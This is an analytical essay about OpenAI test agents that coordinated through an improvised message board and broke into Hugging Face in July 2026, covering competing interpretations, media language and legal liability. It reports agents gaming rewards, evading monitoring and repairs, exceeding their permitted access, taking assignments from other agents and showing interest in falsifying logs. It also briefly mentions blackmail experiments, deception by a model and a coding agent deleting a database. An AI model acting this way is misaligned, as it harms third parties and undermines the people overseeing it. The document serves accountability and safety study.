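Commentators have read the incident as a tool that people left running, as the work of a functional actor, and as the kind of accident that complex systems produce. Salvaggio argues for the tool reading in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock", extending the "stochastic parrot" comparison, because they were one model run 1,200 times, not 1,200 separate minds. In his account, OpenAI built a model to find exploits, gave it tasks with no answer, removed its safeguards and did not watch it. He grants that nobody told it to hack Hugging Face. He argued against the "rogue AI" story again in November 2026, on the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*.

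OpenAI's evidence strongly supports what he says about training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes asking for missing files. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems also increased in one run behind the internal model. Anyone who knew this in June would have had good reason to expect trouble.

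Some of his other claims are too strong, such as his claim that OpenAI turned off "all of the model's safety mechanisms". The company did turn off Sol's hacking filters, and it ran both models without the system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its products. But neither was a "helpful-only" model, a version that developers train to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The refusal and the veto also suggest some trained restraint remained.

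Salvaggio is right that the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and scaffolding from its products, and found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the number of runs also matters. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, for example, about ten agents in 20,000 would still compromise infrastructure, and one agent's discovery can be enough if it can share it with the others.

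It is less clear how many of the tasks were impossible. Salvaggio calls 198 of them (22%) effectively impossible because no model had produced a correct answer to them in OpenAI's tests. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot produce the flag in 30 to 40% of tasks, or about 270 to 360. The two figures measure different things. The 198 could include tasks that are merely very hard, and could leave out tasks where the intended flaw cannot produce the flag but some model found it by another route.

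He also says the agents had "no way to quit". They could end their runs, and some did to gather information for the others. But an agent with an impossible task would fail if it stopped honestly, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep going.

OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the attack and made decisions about them, so his claim that the company didn't monitor the test understates its responsibility in one respect. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop it. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. This history supports his emphasis on human choices better than a complete lack of monitoring would. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that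 they were responsible.

The tool reading explains where the agents' habits came from and why they had the opportunity to act on them. It is less helpful on how they worked together. Salvaggio warns that running a model a thousand times may only repeat one mistake a thousand times, which is a fair description of isolated copies. But these copies could share what they found. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. The chance that a single agent makes all three is one in a million, so 1,200 isolated agents have only about a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. If they share discoveries, success is almost certain. Even if the copies were so alike that 1,200 of them were worth only 100 independent agents, sharing would give them a chance of

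(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.25

compared with 0.01% for 100 agents in isolation.

### A functional actor

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents reached Hugging Face's network without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that the models never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down.

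Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* disagreed about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a computer-security professor at the University of Surrey, said the system had done what OpenAI asked and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an allowed way to finish the task. The instructions described by Wijk and colleagues support Hobbhahn's view, because OpenAI had asked for the flag but ruled out every route to it except one.

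The agents' behavior supports calling them a functional actor. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. The agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful and asked the others about access. Another agent found working passwords, and hundreds changed their plans when a break-in began to look possible. An analyst who studied only the aims of OpenAI's staff could not have predicted any of this.

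Events earlier that month provide a test of threat shifting, NIST's term for adversaries changing their methods in response to safeguards. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had misused and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. They also found a new way to leave messages. These were not the same agents that OpenAI had blocked, and the internal model may have learned to look for such routes in training, but neither point affects how far an engineer should trust the repair.

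Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This rough comparison fits the idea that agents turned to forbidden routes when the permitted one failed. The comparison is imperfect because agents with solvable tasks could finish early, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

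Exposure to other agents also seems to have mattered a great deal. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the board. Yet of 533 agents active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in. These agents were not a random sample, because they had already gone looking for forbidden routes. Still, a developer who tested agents one at a time could easily underestimate how likely they are to join such an attack when in a group.

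The functional reading also fits some details poorly. Many agents hoped to find something useful by breaking into Hugging Face but had no clear idea of how it would help them. Some joined the nearest team with little deliberation. An analyst who assumed that each agent was competently pursuing its own score would have predicted the interest in the scorer, but probably not that hundreds of agents would rush into an attack with doubtful benefits.

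OpenAI writes that the agents behaved as "traditional threat actors" do in coordinated attacks, and that organisations should stop assuming sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Elsewhere in its report, it uses "threat actors" for the outsiders who may deploy such agents deliberately. Comparing the agents to threat actors may benefit OpenAI by drawing attention to the agents' abilities and away from its own decisions, but the sequence of events independently supports the comparison.

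### A normal accident

In 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for failures that are built into complex systems. He argued that even flawless management could not prevent them all. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay published before the two reports came out, applies the idea to the attack on Hugging Face.

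The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay argues that society should likewise treat the 2026 incident as a warning that did little damage, and build teams that can respond to misbehaving agents. Perrow's conclusion from such accidents was harsher: society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

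This reading explains how tolerable weaknesses became dangerous in combination. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack, so it would be a mistake to look for a single broken part. The reading also suggests practical steps that don't depend on what AI systems are, such as giving victims a quick way to find out whose agents are attacking them.

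The incident fits less well with the idea that the accident was inevitable. Perrow thought accidents were hardest to avoid in tightly coupled systems, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. OpenAI had plenty of time to step in, because it had a warning two weeks before the break-in. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. Stephen Casper, a public policy scholar at Harvard, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard.

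The Morris worm is also a poor guide to what the agents of July 2026 would do next. It spread by methods Morris had written into it, so researchers could learn how to stop it by taking the program apart. The agents found new methods as they went. The term "normal accident" describes the setting in which they did so, but an analyst still needs some account of the agents to estimate which part of the system they will try next.

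### The contradiction in "rogue AI"

Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an October essay for Noema magazine, that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory. People who fear rogue AI imagine a system intelligent enough to handle anything in the real world, yet unable to see when it is following a command to absurd lengths. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command. People whose plans run into difficulty can ask whether the plans still make sense, and so take responsibility for them as their own.

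On this account, language models are "plot extenders" that continue a story begun by earlier text and cannot experience the story as absurd. Giving a model tools or a body does not change this, because the model fits each new surprise into the same story. The essay concludes that the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of AI's generality.

This describes most of the agents quite well. They recognised that their tasks were impossible and that the attack was out of bounds, and they carried on. But the agent that refused to take part and the one that vetoed the email did question a plan, and the email was never sent. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a refusal is just another turn in the plot, but then their claim would be about what goes on inside a model, and no behaviour could count against it.

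The contradiction also disappears if people fear something less than a fully general intelligence. A burglar may be very good with locks and never question whether he should steal, and householders still need to plan for him. The attack required skill at breaking into computers and a failure to stop, and evidently both were present. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI systems pose risks, so their argument is mainly a reason to avoid the word "rogue".

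### What the written reasoning is worth

Much of the evidence about motives comes from text that the agents wrote to themselves. The PocketOS agent explained its deletion only afterwards, but these agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, so it can be compared with what they did. They wrote that the scorer worried them, and then spent most of their effort on it. This agreement between their text and their actions is better evidence of a goal, in the predictive sense, than the text alone.

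In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio argues that a model's language is its reasoning, not a report of some hidden reasoning. If he is right, the text helps produce the next action, which, perhaps against his intention, gives an analyst more reason to read it. The investigators also found no sign that agents disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer, although at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions. The investigators don't know why the agents treated their reasoning and the record so differently.

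The agents' expressions of doubt were a much worse guide to what they would do. Many wrote that the attack might be unethical, but this rarely changed their actions, so an analyst who expected restraint because of those passages would usually have been wrong. The passages do show that the agents had the relevant information. This counts against the explanation that they had misread the rules, and it means that clearer rules alone might not have stopped them. These conclusions don't depend on whether the agents felt guilty.

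### Agents trained to cooperate

Many of the agents may have been following instructions from the wrong source, since other agents sent them requests and assignments once they reached the message board. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes their habit of leaving improvised messages grew out of this training. One of its researchers suggested the same explanation to Wijk and colleagues, who could not investigate it because training was outside their scope.

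Some evidence supports it. In the sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. One had a very large budget left but agreed, after the others pressed it, to end its run for an experiment that would help them. An agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to agree unless it thought it had already failed, which this one partly did.

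Cooperation explains how the attack spread better than how it began. The agent that started the board asked for help without an assignment from another agent. The later assignments also trace back to an agent, whereas in a case of misuse they would trace back to a person with a harmful aim. Not every agent treated the board as an authority. One observed, in the investigators' paraphrase, that its task included no instruction for agents to help each other and that the board was therefore risky.

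If obedience to other agents was a large part of the problem, developers should test what an agent does when a stranger on an unofficial channel gives it work. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist messages from unverified channels. It could learn more about the cause by giving agents trained this way impossible tasks in a properly sealed copy of the test. If they ignored one another's messages but still tried to break out, cooperation would explain how 700 agents joined the attack, but not why the first ones looked for a way out.

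## Who answers for the harm: the dispute over "rogue" AI since July 2026

Experiments could show why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but not who should answer for it. Much of the public argument since July 2026 has been about blame, and whether describing AI agents as actors helps companies avoid it.

### The accountability argument

Heidy Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She calls the attack a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility and its neglect of basic engineering practices. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its product look unstoppable.

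The argument is most persuasive when it makes no claim about what AI systems are. Suppose the agents really did have goals. A news report with the agents as the subject of every verb could then be true in every sentence, but it would still leave out the people who trained them to persist, turned off the filters, and decided on 27 June that an earlier run could continue. Readers would have no reason to ask about those decisions. Officials might look for ways to restrain machines when they should be asking why a company failed to seal its test, and rival companies would learn that such failures have few consequences.

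*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), is the account that critics cite most. It describes three "secret AI civilizations" that arose one after another while humans remained "more or less in the dark" about the scope of the conspiracy. Patel may well be right about the scope, but his opening gives no indication that OpenAI staff had looked into an alert two weeks before the break-in.

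The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objects to Patel's description of agents that felt frustration and "sacrificed" themselves, and to his comparison of one of them to Alexander the Great. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she points out that a scientist could describe a viral infection in the same style, though nobody would conclude that viruses feel loyalty. She argues that words such as "civilization" lead readers to imagine motives before anyone has shown that they exist. She also argues that the failures were human. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour is hard to understand without it.

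Both have a point, because one is defending different words from those the other is attacking. "The agents were trying to fool the scorer" helps a reader predict what they would do next. A writer can drop "brave comrades", since it doesn't help the reader predict any more than a plainer description would. Even Olson, who admits she needs to watch her own language, opens her column by writing that the agents "deceived their human overseers".

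The argument is weaker when its supporters add that agents only follow orders. In *'Going rogue'*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of "the Anthropic case" that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. That fairly describes evaluations in which Claude models attacked real systems after their instructions had described a simulation. It doesn't fit the column's other case, the Mythos model's use of false identities, which the UK's AI Security Institute said had happened without specific prompting.

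Companies can also avoid blame without any talk of rogue machines. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, uses the phrase "accountability laundering" for the way the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can each shift the blame to another. All of them are people or companies, so a journalist who removed every human-sounding verb from a report would still have to find out which of them made the decisive choice.

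### The Associated Press and its critics

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder to journalists that began, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." The AP said journalists should avoid giving these systems human characteristics. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* reports that the AP wants them instead to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect.

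Meir had already announced an earlier version of the rule in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, along with a reminder to journalists that the people who build these systems have biases and aims of their own. The reminder reached a much larger audience this time because it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face was disclosed.

Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally, and that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further, saying that AI systems clearly do think and understand. Khlaaf might point out that all three work for companies that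 would benefit if the public blamed machines, but that doesn't make their objections wrong.

Rozenshtein's objection applies to the AP's opening sentence, which makes a claim about what AI systems are. It has little bearing on the practical advice, because a reporter can explain who built a system and whom it harmed without taking a view on whether it thinks. The AP also doesn't forbid descriptions of behaviour. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the edition published in May describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. An agent that does this without wanting anything is close to a functional actor.

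A stricter rule can introduce errors of its own. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by their function and assigning agency to the people who use them. This works well for "the company used software to reject job applicants". Applied to the July 2026 break-in, it could produce "OpenAI used agents to hack Hugging Face", which suggests a decision that nobody at OpenAI is known to have made. "OpenAI ran agents without adequate isolation, and they broke into Hugging Face" is more accurate and still puts the company's failure first.

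Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column supports the AP with a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password needed only a surname and a room number. She asks whether anyone would say the child had gone rogue, and answers that this was just a child with good pattern recognition and a lot of motivation. Her example shows that people can easily talk about motivation without shifting blame. To keep children off its network, a hotel would have to plan for that motivation, and it would still be at fault for the weak password.

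### Does the language change anyone's mind?

The accountability argument includes a prediction that people who read about AI in human terms will blame companies less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, one of the few controlled experiments on the question. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 815 after excluding those who did badly on a reading test.

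Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Four groups read neutral articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each technology, one group's version used human terms and the other's did not. The version with human terms said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, which let the researchers check whether a single session could change views at all.

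To measure blame, the researchers described small and large harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. The effect of the language was the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, with human terms) − (after − before, without them)

The researchers reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured the language making no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the responsibility of all three parties, and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference for developers and deployers, and was inconclusive for users and for the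 AI system. Hou and colleagues concluded that any immediate effect is modest at most.

The warnings had a much larger effect on some views. Participants who read them thought worse of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). They also used more human terms for AI in their own writing afterwards, so worry about AI may encourage such language as well as result from it.

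This is evidence against the general claim that describing AI in human terms quickly changes how people think about it. It is weaker evidence about blame, because the warnings did not change blame much either. For developers and deployers, the data favoured no change by about 3.3 to 1, so someone who started at even odds should end up about 77% confident that there was none. The study shows that one session of reading can alter opinions about AI's effects on society, but it does not show that its questions about blame could detect a shift.

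Rankings can also hide a shift in blame, because a reader who first assigns 90% to a company and 5% to the AI system, and later 50% and 40%, ranks them in the same order both times. The participants also read general explainers, whereas Khlaaf and Olson object to reports of a particular company's failure. A more direct test would give people two accounts of the same incident, one about agents that "broke loose" and one about a company that failed to isolate its software, and ask how large a fine the company should pay. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure could have larger effects. For now, the experiment does not support the accountability argument, but it did not test the most specific version.

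### Responsible and not fully in control

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered the critics soon after the attack in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He argues that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour and that they do not fully control those models. He thinks the Hugging Face attack demonstrates both, since OpenAI left its models running unattended for days and they broke into another company although nobody had programmed them to.

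One of the readers he quotes told him that "the category error" was to accept that there is intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior", and that the only intent comes from the prompt. But an analyst can build a threat model on goal-seeking behaviour, which this reader grants, without any claim about intent. The remark about the prompt also fits poorly with facts that came out later. OpenAI's instructions ruled out every approach but one, so if all the intent came from the prompt, there was no intent to attack Hugging Face. That may be true, but it makes OpenAI harder to prosecute.

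Newton accepts that attributing intent to models can absolve the people who built them, but argues that it need not. "The agents chose the target" implies "OpenAI is not to blame" only if we also assume that whoever chooses the means of a harm is the only one who can be responsible for it. Few people believe this about harm done by children, dogs or contractors. Floridi and Sanders had already distinguished the source of a harm from responsibility for it in 2004.

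Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of language models, holds the same combination of views. In a PBS interview with Brangham and Norris, he said that the agents lack real understanding and are not that smart. But he found their behaviour alarming, said that nobody has to anthropomorphize them to think so, and called for criminal liability for companies that ignore good practice and cause harm. He also read out an agent's remark that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and asked why no monitoring system had caught it, a criticism of OpenAI that depends on taking seriously what the agent wrote.

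### Disloyal employees

Employers have long had to plan for misconduct by the people who act on their behalf, while remaining responsible for them. A bank requires two signatures for large transfers because one clerk may be a thief. Nobody thinks the bank gives up responsibility for its customers' money by treating its clerks as possible thieves. People would blame it more if it took no such precaution.

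In many countries the law goes further and makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, a rule called vicarious liability. In 1862 an English court applied it to a bus company whose driver had pulled across the path of a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had expressly forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing the job it paid him for, even though he did it in a forbidden way.

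The rule has limits. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, posted the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. Although he was a clear example of an insider threat, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he had been pursuing a private grudge rather than his employer's business.

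OpenAI's agents resemble the bus driver more than the auditor, since they were working on an assigned task by forbidden means. But if an agent abandoned its task to gather money or computing power for some other end, and a court applied the rule about employees unchanged, the company could escape liability by showing that the agent had pursued its own aims. Khlaaf's fear is well founded in that case, because a word like "rogue" would describe the company's defence. A legislature that wanted to base AI liability on employment law would have to leave out the exception for agents that pursue their own aims.

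There is a good reason to leave it out. The Morrisons auditor answered for what he did by going to prison, but nobody can imprison an AI system. Victims cannot sue it, because it owns nothing and has no standing in court. Developers can retrain or delete it, as Floridi and Sanders proposed, but that counts as repair rather than punishment.

Deterrence also fails, or at least can't be relied on. The prospect of prison stops some clerks from stealing. Threatening a model with deletion may change what it does, but not reliably for the better. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, a threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail in some runs. The law puts pressure to behave well on both employers and their staff. With AI agents, all of that pressure has to fall on the people and companies behind them, and this difference from human employees is an argument for stricter liability.

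### The man with the hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, made the accountability argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He was asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal. In his answer, quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), Ferguson promised to resist the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many of these cases, audit trails show that people instructed the agents to do things and the agents did them. He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

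The claim about audit trails is wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, because no one told the agents to go there. It also weakens Ferguson's case, because if a company is liable for telling the tool to do harm, a company that told it not to has a defence. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports a better principle that Ferguson suggested, which is that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests result in hacks. Under that rule, OpenAI would be liable for the result of a test it chose to run, whatever its prompt prohibited.

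Comparing AI to a hammer also makes different people responsible in different cases. In OpenAI's case, the developer was using its own agents. But PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, had built neither the agent nor the model. A rule that holds the tool's user responsible would make that small company answer to its customers and exempt Cursor and Anthropic. Ferguson has been wary of blaming toolmakers before. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the deception would be the users' doing.

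The FTC can act without proving that anybody meant harm. It has used its authority over unfair and deceptive practices against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. To show unfairness, it must prove a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, which may be difficult when the victim is another technology company. On 30 September a senior official said the agency would demand documents and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and others. The Milwaukee Sun calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents.

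Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. Those records concern human decisions, so the FTC can collect them without taking a position on whether agents have wills. An assessor studying how an agent responds to obstacles would also need the rest of the log.

### A crime with no criminal

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explained in July that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* similarly states that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would face a felony charge.

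The Act is hard to apply here because, as Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, it applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer. A prosecutor normally has to prove that a defendant committed the forbidden act with the guilty state of mind. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and there is no evidence that any of them intended to enter Hugging Face. The agents did enter it, but the law does not treat them as persons who can commit a crime.

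Both views of what AI systems are make it hard to assign criminal intent for the break-in. If agents have no intent, as Ferguson maintains, then nobody intended it, and if they do, no court can charge them. A company can be guilty because of what its employees intended, but an agent is not an employee, and a judge who treated its aims as the company's would be making new law.

A prosecutor might argue that the staff who let the tests continue after two alerts knew enough to be guilty, but that looks more like recklessness, which means running a known risk. Even the Act's provision on recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's exposure under the Act as an open question, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds no clear-cut answer in existing law.

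A civil case may produce an earlier answer. On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants no money, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Agents cannot obey a court, but the order would still be useful because a company that broke it could no longer claim that it had no notice of the danger.

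### Lawsuits and the price of care

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubt that current law can hold creators liable. They point to the intent requirement and to uncertainty about whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. One of them, Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

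Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

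Under a rule of reasonable care, the description of the agent affects the verdict. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test of carelessness. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that sealing a test environment properly costs $1 million and that a break-in would cost the victims $10 million. An engineer who expects one random fault with a probability of 1% puts the expected loss at $100,000, so leaving out the seal looks reasonable. For a persistent agent that tries 300 times at those odds, the probability is about 95% and the expected loss $9.5 million. The same omission is now plainly careless.

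So treating the agent as a functional actor raises the standard its developer has to meet. A developer in court would do better to argue that software only does what people tell it, and that nobody could have foreseen anything else. Published propensity tests make that defence much harder.

A lawyer could try the opposite defence, that the agent was an independent actor whose choice broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this defence when a stranger intervenes, but less readily when the defendant should have guarded against that intervention, as when a caretaker leaves a door open and a burglar walks in. After the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, OpenAI would struggle to claim that its agents' search for a way out was a surprise.

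Trahan's approach would make these arguments mostly unnecessary, because the developer would pay at either probability. The developer would then have its own financial reason to estimate the risk correctly. However, it might pay for harm that depended mainly on a customer's choices, such as leaving a powerful token in a forgotten file, unless the law let it recover part of the cost from that customer.

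### Matthias's gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the underlying problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it works and can control it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could predict or control. It would then be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

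His argument rests on unpredictability, not on machine minds, so calling an AI system a tool does not answer it. A better answer is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the exact form of the harm. OpenAI could not have known in June that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but that month's alert and its own training records gave it reason to expect trouble. The gap is narrow in this case and wider for a business that rents an agent and has no access to its training.

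Strict liability, the approach in Trahan's draft, closes the gap for compensation because the victim can be paid without proof that anyone behaved badly. The keeper of a tiger, for example, pays for the harm it does even if the cage was sound, because the keeper chose to have a tiger. This still leaves what the philosopher John Danaher called a "retribution gap" in 2016, in which people want to punish somebody for a serious harm but nobody deserves it. They may then settle on a scapegoat, such as the engineer who happened to be on call.

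Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, and that no single remedy closes them all. One person may deserve blame, another may owe the victims or the public an explanation, and a third may have a duty to prevent the next case. The founder of PocketOS, for example, owed his customers an explanation when their bookings vanished, though he had not chosen to have the database deleted.

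### Developers, deployers and assessors

A developer is responsible for what only it could know or change, including the habits its training rewarded, the results of its tests, and its response to warnings. It cannot escape this responsibility by showing that an agent disobeyed, because disobedience is one of the risks it could have measured. It also owes its customers those measurements, since they cannot reasonably be blamed for ignoring what they never saw.

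A deployer is responsible for the accounts and credentials it gives an agent, for the backups, and for having a way to stop the agent. A small firm can make most of these choices without understanding how the model works. Where the developer and the deployer could each have prevented the same harm, a contract can settle in advance how they share the cost, but the victim should not have to find out which of them is to blame before being compensated.

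An assessor who names the model as the threat actor can prevent much of the confusion that Khlaaf and Olson fear by also naming the responsible people in the threat model. Alongside the agent's likely routes, it can list who set each permission, who receives the alerts and who has the authority to stop a run. On 27 June, a record of who had the authority to stop the run would have mattered more than any description of the agents.

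This also applies to assessors. The AI Security Institute was the deployer in the Mythos test, which it ran, and the maintainer whom the model tried to deceive had never agreed to take part. The evaluations in which Claude models entered real systems came from an outside partner, so a company whose job was to make AI safer may be partly responsible for the faulty isolation. Anyone who tests whether an agent will break out should decide beforehand who will notify and compensate the people it reaches if it does.
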